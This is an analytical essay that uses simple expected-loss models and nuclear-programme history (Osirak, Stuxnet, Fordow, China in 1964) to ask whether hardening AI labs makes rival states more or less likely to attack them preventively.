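The numbers in this model are illustrative and don't estimate anything about real governments. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival's AI project will be decisive, giving the rival lasting dominance. An attack would stop the project with probability *s*. Stopping a decisive project would avert a loss *L*, and attacking would cost *C*, which includes the risk of retaliation. A government that cares only about expected losses attacks if

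*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Let *L* be 100 and *C* be 20. If the lab has ordinary security and *s* is 0.8, an attack is worthwhile when *p* is above 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. If hardening cuts *s* to 0.3, *p* has to be above 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67.

Suppose the government starts with *p* at 0.3 and has a monitor, such as a spy in the lab, that is right 90% of the time whether the project is decisive or harmless. If the monitor raises an alarm, *p* rises to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.79. If the monitor stays quiet, *p* falls to about 0.05.

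The table shows what the rival does in each case. The rival's expected loss includes what it loses by attacking and the harm from any decisive project it fails to stop.

| The lab | When does the rival attack? | Chance of attack | Rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and easy to sabotage | After an alarm | 34% | 15 |
| Hidden but easy to sabotage | Always | 100% | 26 |
| Visible but hard to sabotage | After an alarm | 34% | 29 |
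| Hidden and hard to sabotage | Never | 0% | 30 |

A lab that hides its work without protecting it is in the most danger. The rival can't rule out a decisive project, and its initial suspicion of 0.3 is above the 0.25 threshold for attacking. So it attacks every time, even though 70% of the projects it attacks are harmless. With a monitor, only about one attack in five hits a harmless project.

In this example, protection prevents an attack only when the rival is also blind. A rival that has received an alarm puts *p* at 0.79 and attacks even the well-protected lab. Hardening would have to push *s* below about 0.25 to deter this rival.

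Even a weak monitor can prevent the automatic attack. If it were right only 60% of the time, a quiet signal would still lower *p* to 0.22, just under the threshold for a poorly protected lab. But the monitor would raise the alarm 46% of the time, and most of those alarms would be false.

### Hardening with advance notice

A lab that is both hidden and hard to sabotage is the safest for its owner but the worst for its rival, so the rival has a reason to act before the work is finished.

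Suppose the lab is still visible and easy to sabotage, and the monitor has not yet reported. The rival expects a loss of 26 if it attacks now and 15 if it waits for the report, so it waits. Then the owner announces that the lab will be hidden and well protected within a year. This raises the expected loss from waiting to 30, while the expected loss from attacking stays at 26. The rival now attacks, even though the AI project itself has not changed.

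The margin is narrow, because the rival would still wait if the attack itself carried a loss of more than 24 instead of 20. For a nuclear-armed rival, the real loss could be far higher than that. The result also depends on timing. If the rival had put *p* at only 0.1 when it heard the announcement, its expected loss would have been 22 from attacking and 10 from waiting. Owners can therefore harden a lab more safely while rivals still think its research is unlikely to be decisive.

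This is awkward for the SL5 Task Force's plan, which is to prepare the slow parts of SL5 early and let a lab put off the daily restrictions until it needs them. A lab would probably need them when it was close to automating its research, and by then *p* might be high. The plan allows six months for the final lockdown, during which staff habits would change but some old weaknesses would remain. A lab that adopted the restrictions earlier would lose more research time but would be less likely to alarm anyone.

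Some kinds of hardening also give a rival more warning than others. The rival can see a bunker being dug in satellite images, but it may notice better computer security only when its spies stop reporting.

Hardening against cyberattacks may also lead a rival to choose a more violent attack. Suppose the rival rates the downside of a cyberattack at 5 and that of a missile strike at 60, and the cyberattack works 60% of the time while the missile strike works 80% of the time. After an alarm, the rival would much prefer the cyberattack. If better computer security cut the cyberattack's chance of success to 5%, the cyberattack would no longer be worth trying, but a missile strike would still be slightly better than doing nothing, so the rival would launch the missiles.

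### Information and commitment

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability, wrote *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article that much of the theory of preventive war builds on. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they may still fail to reach it because each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and has reasons to misrepresent them. Each may also doubt that the other will keep to the settlement once doing so is no longer in its interest.

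Preventive war is a case of the second difficulty, which scholars call a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to treat a weakening rival well, but the rival knows the promise will be hard to enforce later. The rising state may be unable to offer enough today to make up for what its rival expects to lose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Robert Powell's 2006 work as the standard example of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

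Better spying can't solve that problem. Spying helps keep the peace when it shows China that an American lab is serving customers, but if the lab is months from a decisive advantage, it shows China a reason to attack. In the model too, a reliable monitor protects harmless projects and exposes dangerous ones.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro combine the two difficulties in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They study shifts in power that a state causes by deciding to arm, whereas many earlier theories study shifts that nobody chooses, such as those caused by economic growth. If the rival can see the decision perfectly, peace holds, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from arming. If the rival may miss the decision, the state is tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new weapons only once it has them. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Their example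 is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

They also find that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. A hidden lab that is easy to sabotage faces that risk, so their theory supports the worry about labs that keep out spies but stay exposed to missiles.

It also points to a weakness in the simple model, which treats *p* as fixed. Fear of sabotage may keep an owner from starting a decisive project, as supporters of MAIM hope, so an owner who loses that fear may start one. Suppose a lab becomes hidden and hard to sabotage, and its rival concludes that the owner now has nothing to lose by trying for dominance. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.7, it passes the threshold of 0.67 and the rival attacks, so protection that looks sufficient at first may not be once both sides have adjusted to it.

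The attacker may also be the state that is ahead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as war to deny them to a rival. Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise notes that a state with AGI might attack to preserve its lead. That risk would give a trailing country its own reason to harden its labs, and the leader might see the hardening as preparation for a secret attempt to catch up.

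### Is hardening a sign of hostile intent?

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. They are especially concerned about countries with weak AI industries. Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if hardening left it with no hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

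They therefore advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also treat hardening as evidence of hostile intent if the state still refuses transparency after rivals have taken milder measures against it.

How much a rival should infer from a hardened lab depends on how often harmless projects harden theirs too. Suppose 90% of owners who seek dominance would harden their labs, and the rival starts with *p* at 0.3. Seeing a lab harden raises *p* to 0.56 if 30% of harmless labs would also harden, but only to 0.33 if 80% would. Today's level of crime and espionage gives harmless labs plenty of reasons to harden, so the 80% figure seems closer to the truth for ordinary security measures.

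Refusing transparency is stronger evidence that a lab is dangerous, because a harmless lab that foreign agencies are already sabotaging would gain a lot by proving it was harmless. But its government might still refuse because it doesn't want to give in to threats.

A common security standard would make hardening less alarming, because a rival learns little when a lab takes the same precautions as every other lab. A single lab that suddenly moved its staff to an isolated site would attract much more attention. But even under a universal standard, the rival could no longer see what each lab was doing.

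### Protection, punishment and reassurance

Mueller calls his versions of denial, punishment and reassurance "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". In the model, protection lowers the attack's chance of success, threats make the consequences of attacking worse for the rival, and reassurance lowers either the probability that the project is decisive or the loss the rival fears. The next table shows how much the owner would have to change each number, with the others held fixed, to deter an attack on a lab with ordinary security.

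| What the owner changes | Starting value | To deter a blind rival (*p* = 0.3) | To deter a rival with an alarm (*p* = 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack works | 0.8 | Below 0.67 | Below 0.25 |
| Cost of attacking | 20 | Above 24 | Above 64 |
| Loss the rival fears | 100 | Below 83 | Below 31 |

A modest change in any of them is enough to deter a rival that is only suspicious, but deterring a rival with good evidence of danger takes a much larger change. An owner can also combine smaller changes, and Mueller expects the United States and China to use all three approaches to some extent.

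Protection deters an attack only if the attack is expensive enough that failure matters, a limitation Mueller mentions only in a footnote. If the cost in the model were 1 instead of 20, the rival would attack the well-protected lab even after a quiet signal. To deter a blind rival at that cost, the owner would have to reduce the attack's chance of success below about 3%. Conventional wars are almost always expensive, but some ways of attacking an AI project need very little money. Hardening is therefore unlikely to stop states from trying covert cyberattacks, although it can make most of them fail.

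Under "protect and preempt," a state might also attack its rival's means of sabotage before the rival can use them, which would itself amount to a preventive attack. Mueller warns that this could start a major war.

Threats work best against large attacks, since it is easy to identify who launched a missile strike. The punishment would probably have to go beyond the attacker's own AI projects, because a state losing the race would gladly sacrifice those to destroy its rival's. Mueller compares it to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. An exact threat may be more believable, but the attacker can infer from it how far it can go without being punished, and leaders dislike committing themselves in advance. Because no threat works well against an anonymous saboteur, Mueller thinks better tools for tracing attacks are desirable under any strategy.

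Reassurance matters because states also attack when doing nothing looks worse than attacking. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel the same way. An owner could reassure them by sharing technology, disclosing more about its work, or leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack.

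Some of these approaches conflict, since protecting a project makes it less open to attack. Mueller also warns that transparency can ease a rival's suspicions while improving its ability to attack. He doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

But Mueller, unlike Hendrycks and Khoja, does not see hardening as provocative. Most measures that protect AI projects add little offensive military power, and he thinks many kinds of resilience threaten nobody. This view of a missile shelter or a spare power line is reasonable if the rival mainly fears an invasion. It is less convincing if the rival fears the AI project itself, because then anything that ensures that the project survives also protects the threat. Mueller and the supporters of MAIM disagree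 about hardening largely because they disagree about how dangerous a rival's AI would look.

He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. A less alarming account of AGI would lower *p* without changing any lab's security. The US government has limited influence over how AGI is described, because companies that need investors have strong incentives to promise as much as they can.

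### Resilience without mutual sabotage

Mazarr doubts that states will face the sudden choice in the model. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. He also thinks many of its benefits will take years to become tangible, because people will still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. *p* should therefore be low at any given moment. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts also regard the competition as gradual and don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

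He calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

- The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere.
- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
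- It would make its AI industry and the rest of society more resilient, for example by protecting infrastructure and preparing to work through disruption.

Mazarr relies mainly on resilience. A government that could survive an attack and retaliate would have less need to panic, and its rival would gain less by attacking first.

Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the US AI industry to make it resilient, but he also wants the best possible intelligence about China's. If both countries followed his advice, each would be trying to see what the other was trying to hide. The result might be labs that are both hidden and hard to sabotage. In the model, the rival never attacks such a lab once the work is finished. But both countries would first have to go through the period of advance notice, and Mazarr's promises of restraint would have to hold throughout it.

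His strategy is safest if he is right that progress will be gradual. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that some changes inside labs can be quick. However, a fast change in how a lab works need not produce a fast change in military power.

Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, not to win the race to AGI or slow it. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

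Besides guarding data centres, the strategy includes countermeasures, which also reduce the motive to attack. A country that can cope with a rival's new weapons loses less if the rival gets ahead. In the model, an alarm stops leading to an attack on a poorly protected lab only once the feared loss falls from 100 to about 31. A country can work towards this without anyone's permission and without seeing into a foreign lab. But if the United States adopts the strategy and China doesn't, it mainly reduces America's reasons to attack China, and China would still fear American AI.

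### Can the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reduce those fears by convincing other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They call such a threat "trampling".

An ordinary promise from the United States is hard to trust because powerful AI might make the country so strong that the consequences restraining it today would no longer matter. Its intentions can also change as new leaders take office, and existing leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. An aggressive government could behave well for years while it waited for its advantage.

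Patell and Guest discuss two ways to make a promise more believable. One is a costly signal, in which a government accepts a loss that an aggressive government would not accept, or arranges to suffer one if it breaks its word. The usual example is a public commitment that the government would damage its reputation by breaking. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough when breaking the promise could bring something as valuable as lasting dominance, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The other way is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes trampling very difficult or impossible. These guarantees would be more convincing, but many of them depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

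The problem becomes easier when rivals are uncertain. Before attacking, a rival has to believe that AI can give a country decisive dominance, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use that dominance to trample others. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three are true is then 34%, which in the model is enough for the rival to attack a hidden and poorly protected lab. If American reassurance lowered only the last figure from 70% to 50%, the total would fall to just under 25%, and the rival would hold back. Reassurance can therefore work without fully convincing the rival. It also needn't last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

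One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. A lab could publish such a document, but a rival would also want to know whether the lab had trained its most powerful model to follow it, and that is harder to check when the lab is better hidden. Public commitments and changes to the laws on using force don't have this problem, since foreigners can observe them without entering a lab.

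### What governments and players have done

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that a government at war may regard commercial data centres as targets. They provide little evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI, because that war had other causes.

American analysts have also begun to discuss preventive strikes openly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Stokes writes that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the United States should consider extreme actions, including strikes on the data centres behind the Chinese system before it is finished. Officials would first have to work out which facilities to hit. Better Chinese concealment could make such a strike impractical, or lead planners to choose more targets.

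RAND has used exercises to study how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants discussed a national security crisis involving AGI with a simulated National Security Advisor. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This fits the model, in which a higher *p* or *L* makes an attack more attractive, and it supports Mueller's advice against overselling AGI. In 2026, RAND published initial observations from a game called Breakwater about instability in the US-China AI rivalry (RAND, *Abby Doll — Publications*). Such games may not show how real leaders would act, because players don't face the risk of starting a nuclear war.

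Specialists disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is overall. Patell and Guest describe Hendrycks and his co-authors as the most convinced that it is likely, and Burdette and co-authors as the least convinced.

### Does knowing a rival's progress calm a race?

A rival that can see that a lab is harmless has less reason to attack it, but may still use what it learns to race harder. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps expects openness to help, because she thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She argues that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable because it would shorten that period and give both sides similar expectations. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that speed is dangerous too, since fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety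 and security.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, where 1 guarantees that its AI won't cause a disaster. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

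Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by an amount *d* and chooses a level of care *x*. The follower can overtake it only by cutting its own care to just below *x* − *d*. If *e* is the level of enmity between the teams, this is worthwhile when *x* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*x*, the value to the follower of letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore be no more careful than *d* ÷ *e*. With complete enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's care is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

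If the teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third, and the average chance of disaster under complete enmity is 67%. If neither team knows either capability, including its own, both choose a care level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Knowing the teams' capabilities makes this race more dangerous because the leader learns exactly how much care it has to give up to stay ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors find that more teams and greater enmity can also raise the risk, particularly if taking risks matters more than skill.

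Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualify this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model keeps the trade-off between safety and speed, and the three cases in which teams know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. But it varies how decisive a small lead is. In Armstrong's model the team that is slightly ahead always wins, while in theirs it may only have a better chance of winning. Races in which a small lead counts for more are usually more dangerous.

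They find that competitors have little reason to take risks when they learn they are far apart, because cutting corners is unlikely to change the result, but a strong reason when they learn they are close. If China is only months behind the United States, better information could therefore lead both countries to take more risks. If recursive self-improvement opened a wide gap, the trailing side might stop cutting corners once it learned how far behind it was, but it might also attack.

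Neither model includes sabotage. In both, disasters are accidents caused by too little care, so the models can't show whether hiding a lab makes war more likely. They do raise the possibility that closing a lab to foreign spies makes an attack more tempting and an accident less likely.

The effect of information also depends on what each country wants most. RAND has modelled the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A state in that position would keep racing even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma. Each side's first choice is for both to hold back, and it races only because it fears the other will race.

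One argument against racing to build superintelligence starts from the assumptions that usually support it, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. If so, a race would invite a great-power war, since the losing side would have good reason to attack. The race would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and even a victory could undermine liberal democracy by concentrating power. A government that considered all these risks would prefer a mutual halt to a race it expected to win.

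In a trust dilemma, observation can help rivals stop racing. Suppose a state values a mutual halt at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and halting alone at 0. It should halt only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too, so a state that is 50% sure keeps racing. If a monitor that is right 90% of the time reports that the rival has halted, the state's confidence rises to 90% and it halts as well. Without the monitor, two states that both wanted to stop could keep racing indefinitely.

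Other analysts reach conclusions similar to Katzke and Futerman's. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Root models the race as a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), then adds dangers shared by both countries that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and could create the conditions for cooperation.

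All of this depends on how leaders rank the outcomes. A president who expects to win and thinks the dangers of superintelligence are exaggerated is in a prisoner's dilemma, and learning that China had stopped would only encourage him to continue. If the president fears those dangers, but neither side can see into the other's labs, both lack the evidence that would let them stop.

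## What happened when sabotaged nuclear programmes were hardened?

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from pulling ahead, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which it makes in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which it usually makes by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Making either material requires large, specialised plants that a rival can find and damage. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons, and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

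### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. Israel had tried milder methods first, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Its agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at a French factory in 1979, and they may have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. This sequence roughly matches the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe for AI.

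Israel knew where the reactor was, who had designed it and who would supply its fuel, but experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium it could produce. Reiter collects their estimates. The last column below is based on 5 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, the amount needed for a very sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
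|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

The US Congressional Research Service was the least worried, estimating shortly after the raid that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years even if it had evaded every inspection.

Reiter doubts that Iraq could have evaded them. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if they had noticed anything suspicious.

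For years, many officials considered the raid a success. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

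Historians still disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter writes that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist, and several people familiar with the programme dispute Hamza's account. The Arms Control Association reports that Iraqi scientists were already studying uranium enrichment, although Iraq later declared that its leaders decided to pursue it only after the raid.

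The growth of the programme after 1981 is much clearer. Reiter reports that it had 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison to work on the programme. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their facilities, mask the heat they gave off and build walls that would blow out in an explosion, leaving the rest of the building standing.

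Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on at sites they never visited. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (The Independent, 2021) reports that the US State Department's intelligence branch had predicted that Iraq would try to evade inspectors. American war planners still missed most of the programme. Their target list on 16 January 1991, just before the Gulf War air campaign, contained only two nuclear-related targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors eventually found more than 20 sites. The air force never attacked Furat, one of these sites, because planners thought it was a general industrial plant, according to Reuters's *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

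The time gained by the raid is hard to estimate. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that without the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. If Reiter is right about the French technicians, Osirak would not have given Iraq an arsenal any sooner, and the raid gained no time. If he is wrong, the raid may have gained several years. In either case, it led Iraq to replace a reactor that foreigners visited daily with a much larger programme that they couldn't see.

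Hiding Iraq's programme led to neither inspections nor, for almost ten years, an attack. In the attack model, a rival that loses sight of a project stays suspicious and may strike. Iraq's enemies instead became less suspicious because they believed the project had ended. Braut-Hegghammer warns in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that a successful strike can create this "false sense of security".

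The IAEA dismantled most of Iraq's nuclear programme only after Iraq had lost a war it started for other reasons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* compares Iraq's concessions with the threats and assurances it received. In 1981, the threat was credible but not severe, Iraq had little assurance that it would be left alone if it complied, and it conceded nothing. It conceded in 1991, when the threats were severe and the assurances were credible. It refused again in 1994, when the threats were just as strong but the assurances were weak. On this evidence, threats alone were a poor way to obtain inspections.

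### Stuxnet and the mountain at Fordow

Iran built the centrifuge halls of its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, underground. An exiled opposition group revealed the site in 2002. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached them, probably on a portable drive. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

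Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that this was more than the usual breakage and that Stuxnet could explain it. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, so Iran lost about 11.5% of them. Enrichment also stopped for a time in November 2010. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet caused that too.

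Analysts could make these estimates because IAEA inspectors visited the plant and published centrifuge counts every few months. The saboteurs could read the same reports to see how well the worm was working. A secretive AI lab would be unlikely to publish comparable information.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from a few months to about two years. The sabotage did not persuade Iran to give up the programme, and by 2013 the country had installed around 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as before the breakages.

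Stuxnet also doesn't explain Iran's most famous hardened site, its second enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies under some 80 metres of rock in a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had already spent years building it in secret when the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, before most of the centrifuge losses. Iran was evidently preparing for an air attack, and it didn't need to suffer a successful attack first. Its precautions were better at protecting the centrifuges than at keeping the plant secret, since Western intelligence agencies found it before it had enriched any uranium.

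### Inspection and then heavier attack

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers that cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and banned enrichment at Fordow for 15 years. Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow every day and monitor uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran objected to their entering an undeclared site, the dispute could last no more than 24 days. The American government estimated that under the agreement Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

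Fordow is the best example in the nuclear record of a hardened site opening to inspectors. Its hardening may have contributed to that outcome by making a military solution look less attractive. But Iran was also under severe economic sanctions, and the United States had offered to lift many of them and to accept some enrichment on Iranian soil. Without those offers, a hardened plant might only have led the United States to plan a bigger bomb, which American engineers were developing anyway.

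President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the following year. In February 2021, it began restricting inspectors, and in April someone cut the electricity at Natanz. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explains that centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and if the main and backup power fail together, they vibrate and can break apart. Within a week of the blackout, Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and close to the 90% typical of weapons.

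Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Israeli bombs could not reach the underground halls at Fordow, so on 22 June American aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs there and two more on Natanz. Burying Fordow did not prevent an attack, but it meant that the attack required a superpower's bombs. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years.

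Lawfare credited the American strikes with setting back the programme and apparently stabilising the conflict. The calm lasted about eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were among the places hit in the new war.

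Inspectors have known far less about Iran's nuclear programme since the first strikes. By November 2026, Iran had not let them return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The agency could not account for Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which its director general has said could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month.

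Iran also has a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever seen. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

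Iran blames the attacks for the lack of inspections. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports Iran's position that talks on inspections can't resume while the American president is threatening further strikes. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. State broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador told the agency that critics were reversing cause and effect.

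Britain, France, Germany and the United States call this stonewalling and say the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping its enemies uncertain about the uranium, but it isn't the first country to bar inspectors after an air raid. When Iranian aircraft bombed Osirak in 1980, Iraq kept the IAEA out for several months, saying the building was unsafe. French technicians stayed at the site, however, and inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. There are no such outside technicians at Fordow or Isfahan.

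### The Chinese programme that Washington left alone

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme, as Israel later attacked Iraq's. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

American officials had satellite and aerial photographs of several Chinese plants, but they couldn't be sure they had found every plant. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that even a successful attack would probably stop production for only four or five years. It also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance too little to justify the political damage and risk of war from an attack.

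On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, though they still hoped to sound out the Soviet government again. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Intelligence analysts had seen the test site being prepared but had thought a test before the end of the year unlikely. They were also surprised that the bomb used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. An attack based on their understanding of the programme might have missed an important source of bomb material.

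China hardened its nuclear programme even though nobody had attacked it. From 1964, Mao Zedong moved much of the country's defence industry to the mountainous interior, partly for fear of American or Soviet bombing. Workers spent years hollowing out a mountain near Fuling for a plutonium plant, which the government abandoned in the 1980s before it was finished. No foreign inspectors visited the weapons plants, but the United States did not attack, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

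The United States held back despite its uncertainty about Chinese intentions because Johnson's advisers thought the country would be safe even if China succeeded. In the attack model's terms, they put the feared loss low and the cost of attacking high. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would find the same uncertainty much harder to tolerate.

### What makes states attack

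In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a wider pattern across every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The strikes that never happened are important to include because a study of completed attacks couldn't show why governments hold back.

They find that states are more likely to attack when they think the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation doesn't seem to deter attackers, who will accept substantial losses if the threat looks serious enough. China in 1964 fits the first finding, since Washington did not think the threat serious enough to attack.

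These results support the expectation of some supporters of MAIM that governments will act when they are frightened. They give less support to the idea that threatening retaliation would protect an AI project. But most of the countries in the study were trying to get their first nuclear weapon, so they couldn't threaten a nuclear response. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a few bombs, and decided against it. That is only one case, but it resembles a confrontation between the United States and China over AI more closely than Osirak does.

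There have also been few actual attacks. In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer counted only three limited attacks on nuclear infrastructure, leaving out bombing during wider wars: the Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Osirak, and Israel's 2007 strike on an alleged reactor in Syria. Syria isn't known to have rebuilt its reactor, so a strike doesn't always lead to a larger secret programme.

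She hypothesises that the effect depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country that has only begun its research may decide that starting again is too expensive. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have more invested in continuing. Iran is the obvious test, but nobody outside the country can yet say whether the strikes made its leaders more determined to build a bomb or less able to build one.

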